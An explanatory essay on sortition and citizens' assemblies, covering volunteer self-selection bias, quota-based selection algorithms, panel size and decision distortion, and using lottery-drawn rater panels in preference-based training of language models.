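# Random selection and machine learning for choosing representative panels

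## How a lottery produces a panel, and why volunteers distort it

Sortition means choosing people by lottery for a public task. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly. A lottery picks a few dozen to a couple of hundred members of the public, who spend several weekends learning about and debating a question such as abortion law or climate policy, then make recommendations, usually to a government or parliament. The members form the panel, and the people on whose behalf they meet are the population. Supporters hope that the panel will resemble the public more closely than an elected chamber does. Whether it does depends on how people get onto it, and organisers don't fully control that, because in nearly every modern assembly people can decline the invitation.

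In the fifth century BC, Athens filled most of its public offices by lot from citizens who volunteered. It chose jurors with a kleroterion, a stone slab with ten columns of slots, one for each Athenian tribe, which the Harvard computer scientist Ariel Procaccia describes in Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. A magistrate put the volunteers' bronze tokens in the slots and released marbles of two colours in random order. One colour put a whole row of ten men, one from each tribe, on the jury, and the other dismissed the row. Common-law courts still draw jurors by lot. The modern citizens' assembly dates from 2004, when British Columbia asked 160 residents to review its voting system. Ireland's 99-member assembly of 2016–17 recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 66 per cent of voters backed repealing the constitutional ban. France convened an assembly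 of 150 people on climate policy in 2019.

### From population to panel

Political theorists usually have a one-step lottery in mind, in which panel members are drawn at random from the whole population. With k seats and a population of N, each person's chance of selection is k/N, or about one in 545,000 for 110 seats and 60 million people. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) explains that this gives everyone the same chance of a say. It also gives any group that makes up x per cent of the population x per cent of the seats on average, whether or not anyone thought of the group beforehand. On a large enough panel, the group's actual share will probably be close to that average.

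A randomly drawn panel matches the population only roughly. On a 110-seat panel, a group that makes up a fifth of the population would get 22 seats on average, but anything from 14 to 30 would be unremarkable. A group that makes up 2 per cent would get no seats in about one draw in nine.

The larger problem is that a uniform one-step lottery mirrors the population only if the people drawn have to serve, a condition that Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) state explicitly in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* If people can decline, the panel can be unrepresentative on any characteristic related to willingness to take part.

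So organisers select the panel in stages. They first invite a large random sample of the population. People willing to serve reply, usually with a few details about themselves, and form the pool. Organisers then use a selection algorithm, a procedure for drawing names, to choose a panel from this pool. The panel must meet quotas, which set the minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given characteristic. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel with between 19 and 21 women.

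The House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to discuss how the country should reach net zero emissions. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households, where an estimated 60,000 eligible people lived. Of those people, 1,727 volunteered and 110 got seats.

That is a response rate of about 2.9 per cent, which is typical. Flanigan and colleagues, after talking to several of the non-profit organisations that run these draws, put the usual rate in 2020 at between 2 and 5 per cent. Other figures are higher. For the Swiss Citizens' Assembly of 2025, the University of Zurich's *Sortition* page gives about 22,000 people invited and 2,004 registered, or 9 per cent. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* gives 4 per cent for large and onerous assemblies, 30 per cent in a couple of exceptional cases, and an average of 15 per cent across all forms of assembly.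 Some of this spread is real, since a short panel is less of a commitment than a long one. Some of it may come from different denominators, so the rates are hard to compare unless the denominator is given. The British figure is 2.9 per cent of people but nearly 6 per cent of households. In France, where the recruiters worked by telephone, Fabre and colleagues count 4,100 people who expressed interest, which is 4 per cent of the 96,500 numbers contacted or 36 per cent of the 11,400 people who picked up or answered a text message.

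People who volunteer differ from everyone else, a problem statisticians call self-selection bias. Without it, a low response rate would do little harm, because the 3 per cent of the public who said yes would be a smaller random sample, and organisers could draw from it at random. Of the British volunteers, 63 per cent had the highest level of education, against 27 per cent of the population, according to Scientific American. If the letters reached a fair cross-section of the country, the best-educated must have said yes about 4.6 times as often as everyone else (roughly 6.7 per cent of them, against 1.5 per cent of the rest). A random draw from that pool would have given them about 69 of the 110 seats, compared with 30 if seats had matched their share of the population.

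Sending twice as many letters brings in about twice as many volunteers, skewed in the same way. But a larger mailing can bring in enough people from a group that is scarce among volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues found only four people in the British pool who were "not at all concerned" about climate change. The group's share of the population was equivalent to six or seven seats, so no selection algorithm could have given it full representation from that pool.

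The education skew appears in all three countries. French recruiters got particularly few acceptances from people with lower qualifications. In Switzerland, men, highly educated people and frequent voters were overrepresented among those who registered, according to the University of Zurich's *Composition* page.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Quotas correct the skew in the characteristics they cover. Whether the resulting panel is "representative" or "unbiased" depends on which of three meanings is intended. One is that everyone has the same chance of a seat. Another is that every group gets its share of the seats on average, across all the panels the lottery could have produced, which is roughly what statisticians mean by an unbiased procedure. The third is that the selected panel matches the population on a list of features, meaning recorded characteristics such as age group,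 sex or education.

Equal chances guarantee each group its proportional share of seats on average, because a group's expected number of seats is the sum of its members' chances. They don't guarantee that any particular panel will be representative. For example, suppose a village of 50 women and 50 men needs a panel of ten, and the mayor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she draws ten women at random, and if it lands tails, she draws ten men. Every villager has a one in ten chance of selection, and each sex gets five seats on average, but every possible panel is all women or all men.

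Suppose the mayor now reserves five seats for each sex and calls for volunteers. Twenty women and five men volunteer. All five men get seats, while each woman has a one-in-four chance. The panel matches the village exactly on sex, but the volunteers' chances are far from equal. If the mayor had given all 25 volunteers the same chance, the panel would have had eight women and two men on average.

Whether that is unfair to the women depends on where one starts counting. Suppose that every man was equally likely to be among the five volunteers, and every woman equally likely to be among the twenty. Before the call went out, a man had a one in ten chance of volunteering, after which his seat was certain. A woman had a two in five chance of volunteering and then a one in four chance of a seat. Each therefore had a one in ten chance of joining the panel, because the unequal draw exactly cancelled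 the unequal volunteering.

Much of the research on sortition depends on distinguishing these two probabilities. The selection probability is a volunteer's chance of getting from the pool to the panel. The end-to-end probability is the chance that a member of the population receives an invitation, volunteers and gets a seat. Flanigan and colleagues aimed to equalise end-to-end probabilities in a 2020 paper, then in 2021 made selection probabilities as equal as the quotas permit. As the village example shows, these two aims can conflict.

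The cancellation also fails easily. If only the older women in the village volunteer, the younger women have no chance of being selected, and counting the women and men on the panel won't reveal this. Adding an age quota may not help, because a panel with five women and five men, five of them young and five old, could still consist of five old women and five young men.

Something similar happened in British Columbia. According to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *How members were selected*, the organisers wrote to 15,800 people from the voters' list, 200 in each of 79 electoral districts, with equal numbers of men and women and an age distribution that matched the district's. From those willing to serve in each district, they eventually drew one man and one woman out of a hat. The resulting panel of 158 was perfectly balanced by sex and district but had no Aboriginal members,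 although the original 15,800 had included several Aboriginal people, according to Ratner's *British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly*. At the chair's request, the provincial cabinet approved two more seats, which the organisers filled with an Aboriginal man and an Aboriginal woman from the random pool.

Opinions are harder to check than ancestry or sex. The French convention had quotas on six features, none of them an opinion. Fabre and colleagues judge it broadly representative on those six, though people without the *baccalauréat* (the school-leaving qualification) made up 41 to 43 per cent of members and 50 per cent of the population. They also asked members and samples of the public the same questions, and found members somewhat more favourable to climate policy from the start. People who care about a subject may be more willing to give up their weekends for it, which could explain the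 gap. But members answered on the first day of the first session. By then, meeting experts and one another, and knowing that their task was to cut emissions, may already have changed their views, so the survey cannot show how much of the gap came from recruitment.

The Swiss organisers took political orientation and voting frequency into account. Their second draw largely corrected the excess of frequent voters in the pool but left a slight shortage of people who seldom vote.

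### Where machine learning comes in

A computer usually runs the final draw, but in most cases it learns nothing from data. A selection algorithm needs a list of the pool members with their features, the quotas and the number of seats. It needs no record of past assemblies, and running it on one pool does not change how it treats the next. The older "greedy" algorithms fill the seats one at a time, each time picking a random person from a group that is far short of its quota, and start again if they cannot meet the quotas. Newer ones solve an optimisation problem. Procaccia, in Scientific American, compares this to a navigation app searching a huge number of routes for the quickest. The algorithm searches for the lottery that scores best on a stated goal, considering only lotteries in which every possible panel meets the quotas. Leximin, the algorithm in the 2021 paper by Flanigan and colleagues,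 makes the smallest selection probability as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead makes the choice among the allowed panels as random as possible. People can disagree with either goal, but both are stated explicitly, and there is no training data that could introduce a hidden bias.

Machine learning proper, which fits a model to examples, has other uses. One is estimating who volunteers. Organisers know the features of the people who accepted an invitation but nothing about those who did not, so Flanigan and colleagues compared the British pool with a general population survey to estimate each volunteer's participation probability, the chance that a person joins the pool if invited. Researchers also ask language models to answer as a particular person, or kind of person, would, and might use these answers in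 place of answers from people who never volunteered. Finally, developers can train an AI system on a panel's preferences.

This last use builds on preference-based training, a standard way of improving language models. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so raters see a question with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. In the usual method, a separate model learns from many such comparisons to score answers, so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher. Developers then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers,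 with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point, because it may otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Some newer methods leave out the scoring model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Training moves a model towards what its raters prefer. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, point out that rater pools are typically convenience samples, which give some groups too much weight and others too little. The British climate pool had the same problem, but it is often harder to see in rater pools because public preference datasets seldom record enough about the raters to compare them with a population. The PRISM dataset does record enough, and Sana and colleagues used it to draw a panel of raters by lottery.

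## Deciding whether to use a lottery, for whom and with how many seats

An organiser who needs a panel could appoint experts, hold an election or take whoever turns up. A lottery is an odd choice because it ignores all the usual reasons for selecting someone. Political theorists defend it in several ways, and voluntary participation affects each defence differently.

### Arguments for drawing lots

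The sociologist Fredrik Engelstad, whose 1989 account of sortition's benefits shaped much of the later literature, thought the strongest argument for it was equality, since everyone has the same chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues reviewed that literature and found that later theorists support equal chances for different reasons. Some hold that a democracy should consider everyone's preferences equally, while others see a seat as an opportunity that should be equally open to all. Peter Stone, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, sees public office as a good, and an equal lottery as the only just way to share it among people with equal claims.

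The Athenians considered political office a good. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone (2013), in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, doubt that most people still do, given how hard they try to avoid jury duty. They add that the argument for using a lottery when people have equal claims to a good also works for burdens, because people can have equal claims to avoid one. But most citizens now take political equality to mean an equal right to vote and to stand for office, which is compatible with never holding office.

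If a seat is an opportunity, relying on volunteers does limited harm to fairness. Someone who throws away an invitation has still had the opportunity, so an equal chance of being invited might be all that fairness requires. This argument is convincing only if people are free to accept, and someone who works on Saturdays or looks after a sick parent may not be.

Stone and his co-author Oliver Dowlen instead base their case on the fact that a lottery takes no account of reasons. Dowlen calls this "arationality", and Stone writes of a "sanitizing effect". A lottery shuts out good reasons, such as competence, along with bad ones, such as bribes and party loyalty, so it makes most sense where excluding the bad reasons matters more than keeping the good ones. Whoever would otherwise appoint the members cannot favour friends. Outsiders cannot bribe or threaten members in advance, because nobody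 knows who will be chosen. This protection ends once the names are known, unless members start work at once and someone controls or monitors access to them. Rival factions also have less to fight over. Renaissance Venice chose its head of state, the doge, through several rounds of lottery and election, and the system lasted for five hundred years.

A lottery among volunteers is easier to influence, because a well-organised group can fill the pool with its supporters. Organisers also send the letters and choose the quotas, which gives them some power over the result before the draw begins.

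Many organisers would give a simpler reason for using a lottery, that a random panel resembles the public. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that such a panel can therefore show what the whole public would conclude if all of it could deliberate. For that purpose, Delannoi and colleagues would want a large panel, ideally of several hundred people. They would also want service to be compulsory, because volunteers differ from everyone else. They would accept a system in which everyone drawn has to serve in a short first post or take a course, and people then volunteer for the more demanding posts.

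Few modern assemblies come close to meeting these conditions. Most use quotas instead. An organiser could meet the quotas without a lottery by hand-picking people who fit, but could then also pick the most agreeable 35-year-old graduate from among dozens. The lottery's main purpose in an assembly with quotas may therefore be the one Stone and Dowlen describe, which is to keep the organiser's preferences out of the choices that the quotas leave open.

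Delannoi and colleagues think resemblance to the population matters less than protection against corruption. They would use lotteries mainly to choose guardians of the political system, such as people who write and enforce ethics rules for legislators, monitor elections, or pick one of several electoral maps that experts have drawn.

### Objections, and how far they apply to advice

Elected politicians who want another term have a reason to please their voters, and panel members don't. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, develop this objection against "lottocracy", a system in which people chosen by lot replace elected legislators. Suppose a trade group is known for giving former legislators well-paid jobs. An elected legislator who is tempted to favor the group in the hope of a job still has to keep voters content to win another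 term. A legislator chosen by lot will be out of office next term anyway, so only conscience would discourage them from favoring the group.

Landa and Pevnick consider several safeguards and find them all inadequate. Relying on conscience requires members to give up large rewards voluntarily. Punishing misconduct, as many historical systems did, would deter cautious people from serving. Their replacements might match them in age and sex but be more drawn to risk or fame, so accountability would worsen self-selection bias. A panel that resembles the public is unlikely to pass a law that most of the public would hate, but it might well raise its own pay. Members who serve short terms depend on civil servants, who know more and can outwait them, but longer terms give members more time to build relationships through which they could sell influence.

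Landa and Pevnick also doubt that a lottery would end the power of money, which is what its supporters most dislike about elections. There would be no campaign donors, but an energy company would still want to shape public opinion on climate change, because public opinion shapes the members' opinions. Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher who favours replacing elections with lotteries, replies that advertising can make a candidate likeable but gives an ordinary person little guidance on drafting a law. Landa and Pevnick answer that rich groups could instead promote a broad ideology, then lobby the lottery winners who hold it. They acknowledge that their case is almost entirely theoretical, because no system of government by lottery exists to study. They also accept that no such lobbying emerged around British Columbia's assembly, which they attribute to the fact that its subject, a voting system,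 had no obvious winners and losers in advance.

One way to answer them is to give the panel a narrower job. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, argues that lawmaking is too open-ended a task for randomly selected citizens, and that they should oversee officials instead. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper from 2025, proposes that elected legislators write bills and that juries of 500 to 1,000 people choose among the bills. A jury that meets briefly to settle one question has no power to grant its own members benefits such as a pension.

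The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that giving panels chosen by lottery the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. People outside the panel did not choose its members, cannot remove them and have not heard what they heard, yet would have to accept its decision even if they strongly disagreed. She calls this "blind deference". In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, a reply to her critics, she argues that a theory that requires citizens "to blindly defer to the decisions of others" is not a theory of democracy.

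Her argument depends on how deliberation changes a panel's resemblance to the public, and *Democracy and lottery* (Buchstein, 2019) presents this as a dilemma. A panel may resemble the public on the first day, but several weekends of evidence and discussion are meant to give its members better-informed opinions, which are then no longer the public's. Supporters who say that people should accept the panel's decision because its members are like them are relying on that initial resemblance. If they say instead that people should accept it because the members thought harder, they are asking people to trust a small, better-informed group, as they might trust experts.

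Fishkin's argument offers a solution, because the panel could represent what the public would think after the same process, rather than what it thinks now. Nobody can observe what the public would think, but running two panels on the same question and comparing their conclusions would partly test the claim. Citizens can also defer to a panel without doing so blindly. If they know who sat on it, what evidence it heard and how the votes split, they can decide how much weight to give its conclusion, much as a patient does with a second opinion. This works better for a recommendation, which citizens can reject, than for a binding decision.

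Most of these objections are much weaker when the panel only advises. A government that adopts the advice still has to answer for it at the next election. In Ireland, voters made the final decision on abortion after the assembly gave its recommendation. People also have less reason to bribe a panel member whose vote isn't binding. Landa and Pevnick support randomly selected bodies that improve the information available to policymakers, as long as their conclusions carry no formal or informal authority. Lafont, in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, likewise defends participatory uses of panels over giving them power. Excluding informal authority matters because a minister who announces that "the citizens have spoken" is asking people to defer to the panel much as they would if it had formal power.

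Advice from an unrepresentative panel can still mislead, and the panel's resemblance to the public matters just as much if the government presents that advice as the public's considered view. Another drawback, according to Buchstein, is that members lose motivation when they cannot see how their work affects the eventual decision, which was one reason he once argued for binding powers. He now finds Lafont's criticism convincing and thinks growing polarisation has made these panels less attractive. But he still defends lotteries for some tasks, including decisions on MPs' pay and electoral rules, where MPs have a conflict of interest.

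### Choosing the population

Before a lottery can give people an equal chance of selection, someone has to decide which people are eligible. Suppose a hospital wants a panel to advise on an AI system that would set the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. The population could be everyone living in the area, since they pay for the hospital and any of them might need it. It could be the system's users, which could mean the nurses who operate it or the patients it ranks. Or it could be the people a mistake would hurt most, such as chronically ill patients who come in every few weeks.

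Who should sit on the panel depends on the question. Residents seem the right people to decide whether the hospital should spend public money on the system at all. Frequent patients and nurses know more about how the system should rank a patient who cannot describe the pain. Organisers also need a list to draw from. An electoral roll leaves out residents who cannot vote, and the hospital's records leave out anyone who has not yet been a patient there. No later correction can give a seat to someone missing from the list.

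Suppose the hospital chooses a stakeholder panel, which represents the people the system affects, with 40 seats for a population of 60,000. It could allot the seats in proportion to each group's size or reserve extra seats for the people with the most at stake. The figures below are invented.

| Group | People | Seats by headcount | Seats with extra for high stakes | Chance of a seat with the extra seats |
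|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional patients | 57,000 | 38 | 24 | 1 in 2,375 |
| Frequent patients | 2,400 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 in 240 |
| Emergency staff | 600 | 0.4 | 6 | 1 in 100 |

If selection is by headcount, everyone has a 1 in 1,500 chance, and the staff will probably have no seat. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, define this principle precisely and call it the core. They measure the distance between two people by how much they differ in features such as age and education. A panel represents someone better the closer that person is to, for example, their nearest or third-nearest panel member. Any group of people may claim its proportional share of the seats. A panel is in the core if no group could fill just those seats in a way that represents every one of its members better than the whole panel does. In the hospital, it takes 1,500 people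 to claim one seat, so the frequent patients can claim one but the staff alone cannot.

A plain random draw gives everyone an equal chance but can produce panels far outside the core. Ebadian and Micha's alternative, Fair Greedy Capture, widens a circle around every person at the same rate. When a circle contains enough people to claim a seat, the algorithm draws one of them at random, sets the rest aside and continues. Everyone still has an equal chance, and nobody has to define the groups beforehand. Ebadian and Micha prove that, with a panel chosen this way, no group could use its share of the seats to bring every member more than six times closer to their representatives. They also prove that no method that gives everyone an equal chance can lower that factor below two.

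The core does not account for stakes, since a person who visits twice a month counts the same as one who visits once a decade. Someone who objects to this can still use a lottery. Delannoi and colleagues observe that citizens' access to office should be unequal but impartial when there are legitimate reasons to distinguish between them. The hospital could publish the number of seats for each group, with its reasons, then draw at random within each group.

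Giving small groups extra seats also gives them extra votes. Frequent patients and staff make up 5 per cent of the population but would hold 16 of the 40 seats, so they would need only five of the other 24 members for a majority. The hospital could report the votes by group, or weight them by each group's share of the population, so that a frequent patient's vote counted for 0.16 and an occasional patient's for about 1.6. The small groups would then have plenty of people to speak for them without being able to outvote everyone else. That may be enough if they have extra seats because they know things that others don't, but if they have them because they would suffer the harm, they could reasonably want the extra votes too.

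Relying on volunteers is a poor substitute for openly deciding whom the lottery should include. The political theorist John Burnheim defends drawing from volunteers because it lets the people who care most about an issue decide it. Delannoi and colleagues reply that these people may want something different from everyone else and are not always well informed, citing creationists as an example. Volunteers are also not necessarily the people most affected. A chronically ill patient may be too tired to volunteer, while a healthy technology enthusiast may have plenty of time.

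### How many seats

In a plain random draw from a large population, a group that makes up a share p of the people is missing from a k-seat panel with probability (1 − p)^k, because every draw has to miss it. For a group of 5 per cent, the probability is about 13 per cent with 40 seats and about 0.6 per cent with 100. The group's expected number of seats is kp, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(kp(1 − p)). A group of 10 per cent gets 10 seats out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and between 4 and 16 seats in about 97 per cent of draws.

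| Seats | Chance that a 5% group is absent | Chance that a 2% group is absent | Seats for a 10% group (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 78% | 1.2 ± 1.0 |
| 40 | 13% | 45% | 4 ± 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 10 ± 3 |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 1.8% | 20 ± 4.2 |

The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the panel, so a city needs about as many seats as a country. The top row shows why Delannoi and colleagues think nobody can defend a 12-person jury as a miniature of the public.

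Having one member on a panel is a low standard of representation for a group, because one person can hardly convey how much the group's members disagree with one another. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population gets one seat or none in about 40 per cent of draws for a 40-seat panel. The chance of leaving out a group entirely is higher when there are many small groups. If ten separate groups each make up 5 per cent of the population, a 40-seat draw will leave out at least one of them 77 per cent of the time. With 100 seats, this falls to about 6 per cent.

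Adding seats improves precision slowly, because the standard deviation of a group's share of the panel is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of seats. For a group that makes up half the population, it is about 8 percentage points with 40 seats, 5 with 100 and 2.5 with 400. More seats also cost more and leave less time for each member. If members share an hour of speaking time equally, each gets 90 seconds on a panel of 40 and nine seconds on a panel of 400. Quotas can guarantee seats more cheaply for groups that the organisers can name in advance, which is one reason why panels of 40 to 100 are workable. For a group that nobody thought to name, the figures in the table are still a fair guide to the odds, provided that its members volunteer as readily as everyone else.

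### How good a small panel's decisions are

A panel can have the right mixture of people and still choose badly for everyone else. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) measure how badly. They place people and policy options in one space, where a person's distance from an option represents how much the person would dislike it. The best option for the population has the smallest total distance from everyone, but the panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. To compare the two, they take the population's total distance from the panel's choice, averaged over the lottery, and divide it by the smallest total distance possible. Distortion is the value of this ratio in the worst possible case. A distortion of 1 would mean that the panel always did as well as the whole population could.

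In one small example, ten people face three options with total costs of 101, 39 and 49. Random panels of two choose the worst option in 17 of the 45 possible draws. The average cost over all draws is about 64.6, which is 1.66 times the lowest.

Randomness helps even when the panel is small. If a fixed rule picks a small panel without any randomness, the distortion can be close to 5, because the members may be people whom a bad option suits slightly better. With any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a seat, the distortion is at most 3. Suppose the panel chooses option A although B is best for the population. Its members must be at least as close to A as to B on average, so the distance between A and B is at most twice their average distance from B. Choosing A instead of B can't increase anyone's distance from the outcome by more than the distance between A and B. Since everyone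 has the same chance of a seat, the members' average distance from B, averaged over all draws, equals the population's. The population's expected average distance from the panel's choice is therefore at most three times its average distance from B.

A factor of 3 is not reassuring, and giving everyone an equal chance of selection isn't always enough to bring it near 1. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a lottery that, like the village mayor's coin toss, seats either one half of the population or the other, and its distortion is close to 2. A plain random draw does better because it mixes people. They prove that, with m options, the number of seats needed to get within a fraction ε of the lowest cost grows in proportion to ln(m/ε)/ε², whatever the size of the population. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes roughly four times as many seats, while adding options takes relatively few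 more.

For two options, the bound in their proof comes to 72 seats if the average distance between people and the chosen option may be double the minimum, and nearly 10,000 if it may be only 10 per cent above it. Those sizes are enough for even the worst possible arrangement of people and options, so ordinary cases probably need far fewer seats. In experiments with survey data from Austria and the United States, Caragiannis and colleagues found that distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew, up to 40 members. But they measured distance by demographic features and used the respondents themselves as the options, so the experiments are weak evidence about real policy choices.

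An average also hides unlucky draws. If a handful of people favour an option that everyone else dislikes, a plain lottery will occasionally seat only them, and the social cost of their choice could be nearly n times the minimum, where n is the size of the population. Fair Greedy Capture limits this by spreading the seats across the space. Its distortion, the ratio of that cost to the minimum, never exceeds 127 for panels of three or more. This bound rules out only the worst outcomes, but in the experiments Fair Greedy Capture consistently did better than the plain lottery.

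The model assumes that members choose what suits them best on arrival and never change their minds. Citizens' assemblies exist partly to change what people think, so the theorems concern Lafont's mirror and not her filter. The model also assumes that everyone drawn will serve. If 55 per cent of a population oppose a new road, a plain random panel of 101 will have a majority against it about 84 per cent of the time. But if supporters of the road are twice as likely to volunteer, they will make up 62 per cent of the pool. A panel of 101 drawn at random from that pool will reflect the population's opposition less than 1 per cent of the time, and adding seats would lower that chance further.

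## Setting quotas and inviting people

If supporters of a road volunteer twice as often as its opponents, organisers can respond before the draw by setting a quota on opinions about the road and sending enough invitations for the pool to contain the opponents they need. Both steps require someone to decide which differences between people matter.

### Features and bounds

Most organisers start with the same few features when setting quotas. DemocracyNext's online guide *Before the assembly* lists the usual ones as gender, age, location and one measure of socio-economic position, such as education or type of employment. In *Sortition and its Principles*, Gąsiorowska (2023) found that 29 assemblies held in nine European countries in 2020 and 2021 used largely the same features, with ethnicity and attitude to the topic as common additions.

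These features are attractive partly because census data usually supply their population shares. Socio-economic position is harder to use because it has no single measure. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that selects members for many assemblies, almost always asks volunteers about their education or uses a proxy. One proxy is the Index of Multiple Deprivation, which ranks neighbourhoods, so a graduate renting a flat in a poor area counts as deprived.

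Turning population shares into seats requires rounding. Suppose 22 per cent of a population left school early, 45 per cent finished school and 33 per cent have a degree. On a 40-seat panel, these groups are due 8.8, 18 and 13.2 seats. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) round every figure down, give any leftover seat to the group with the largest fraction, and then allow each group one seat more or fewer. In this example, the ranges are 8 to 10, 17 to 19 and 12 to 14 seats. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population is due 0.4 of a seat and will usually get a range of zero to one, so it may have no seat on the panel. Wider ranges make it easier to find a panel in an unrepresentative pool, but the panel may then match the population less closely.

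Some organisers deliberately depart from proportionality. According to Gąsiorowska, three Polish cities gave districts seats in proportion to the square root of their population, then added seats for the smallest. Under the square-root rule, a district with four times as many people as another gets only twice as many seats, so each of its residents has half the chance of a seat.

### Quotas on opinions

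Few assemblies have set quotas on political views. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), which describes a British panel on energy use, argues that leaving them out has led to political imbalance. That panel's organisers set quotas on political views and concern about climate change, as well as six conventional features.

Kalayci and colleagues asked members of the British public which features they cared about. In their first survey, 1,151 people repeatedly saw two invented candidates for an assembly and chose the one who would represent them better. Each candidate had a 50 per cent chance of matching the respondent on each feature, which let the researchers isolate the effect of each mismatch. For a general-purpose assembly, supporting a different party reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen more than any other mismatch. For a climate assembly,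 a different level of climate concern had the largest effect. A second survey of 576 people included both features in the profiles. Party mattered most, followed by climate concern, and both mattered more than any demographic feature.

Demographic features still mattered, and more to some people than to others. Respondents aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose a general-assembly candidate from another age group. Women were about 12 points less likely to choose a candidate of a different gender, and men about 5 points less likely. Kalayci and colleagues treat these comparisons between groups as exploratory.

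People may also want a panel to include groups that they don't need to represent them. One respondent thought that ethnicity, gender and disability were irrelevant to who represented them, but still wanted the assembly to include people from those groups. The survey asked people about individual candidates, not whole panels, so it can't show which panels they would trust.

Organisers might hope to avoid asking about opinions because opinions correlate with age, education and party. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by treating their 1,151 respondents as a pool and drawing 250 panels of 40 under each of several sets of quotas. They measured how far each panel's mix of climate concern was from the pool's. This difference is easiest to understand as the number of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool.

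| Quotas | Average error in climate concern, in seats out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None (plain random draw) | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic features | 3.8 |
| Demographic features and party | 3.6 |
| Demographic features, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Party was moderately correlated with climate concern in this pool, yet a party quota barely helped. The pool was also the benchmark, so the test measured chance error but not the distortion from volunteering. In a real pool with too many graduates, an education quota would remove any excess concern due to their overrepresentation, but it would not correct for people at every level of education who volunteered because they were worried about the climate.

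Involve's *Representative*, a British guide to running assemblies, says that organisers who set a quota on opinion must already know the population's attitudes from elections or robust surveys. The registration form should use the survey's exact question, because a change of wording can move people from "fairly" to "very" concerned. Opinions are also easier to misreport than age. Still, the experiment is a strong argument for setting the quota directly on opinion when a good survey exists and the topic is likely to attract one side more than the other.

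### Young women, and every other combination

As in the village example, separate quotas on sex and age don't guarantee proportional representation for combinations of the two. Flanigan and colleagues mention young women as one such group. Suppose half the population is female and a fifth is under 30, with equal numbers of young women and young men. A 40-seat panel then needs 20 women and eight people under 30, and both panels below meet these quotas.

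| | Young women | Older women | Young men | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional panel | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Panel without young women | 0 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The obvious remedy is a quota for young women, and quotas for such combined groups work when there are only two features. Six age bands and two sexes make 12 groups, which a 40-seat panel can accommodate. Adding four levels of education makes 48 groups, which is more than the number of seats. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) points out that six features with only three values each produce over 700 groups (3⁶, or 729). If those groups were equally large, each would be due about a twentieth of a seat, which rounds to zero, so none would be guaranteed a place. The organisers would also need to know each group's share of the population, and published tables seldom break the public down by six features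 at once.

Organisers can set joint quotas on a few features and separate quotas on the rest. Ebadian and Micha consider joint quotas on gender and race with a separate quota on income, and note that these may still leave out high-income black women. Someone therefore has to choose which combinations to protect. A permanent assembly can also give small groups their seats over a series of panels. *Temporal Panel Selection* develops this idea, but with 729 equal groups and 40 seats per panel, it would take at least 19 panels to include every group.

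### How many invitations

A quota cannot be filled if too few people in the group volunteer. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and is due 10 of 100 seats, and the organisers want three volunteers for each of those seats, or 30 in all. If 1 per cent of the group's members volunteer when invited, the organisers must invite 3,000 of them, which requires a random mailing to 30,000 people.

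In general, getting v volunteers for each of a group's s seats requires vs/(pq) invitations, where p is the group's share of the population and q is its members' probability of participating. When seats are proportional to population, s equals kp, where k is the total number of seats, and the formula simplifies to vk/q. This number doesn't depend on the group's size, so the group least likely to participate determines how many invitations are needed.

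Having three volunteers per seat leaves a margin for chance and for the other quotas. With 10,000 invitations, the expected number from this group would be exactly ten, and nearly half of all such mailings would produce fewer. Volunteers must also fit the other quotas, and ten retired men from the same city would do little to meet them.

Suppose everyone outside the group volunteers at a rate of 4 per cent. The mailing of 30,000 then produces 1,080 volunteers from outside the group for 90 seats, so each has a one in twelve chance of selection, compared with one in three for volunteers from the reluctant group. If organisers could address the group separately, they would need only 3,000 invitations to its members and 6,750 to everyone else to give every volunteer a one in three chance. In practice they rarely know who belongs to the group before people reply. DemocracyNext suggests sending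 extra letters to areas where under-represented people live, which is less precise because some of the letters will reach neighbours who are more willing to volunteer.

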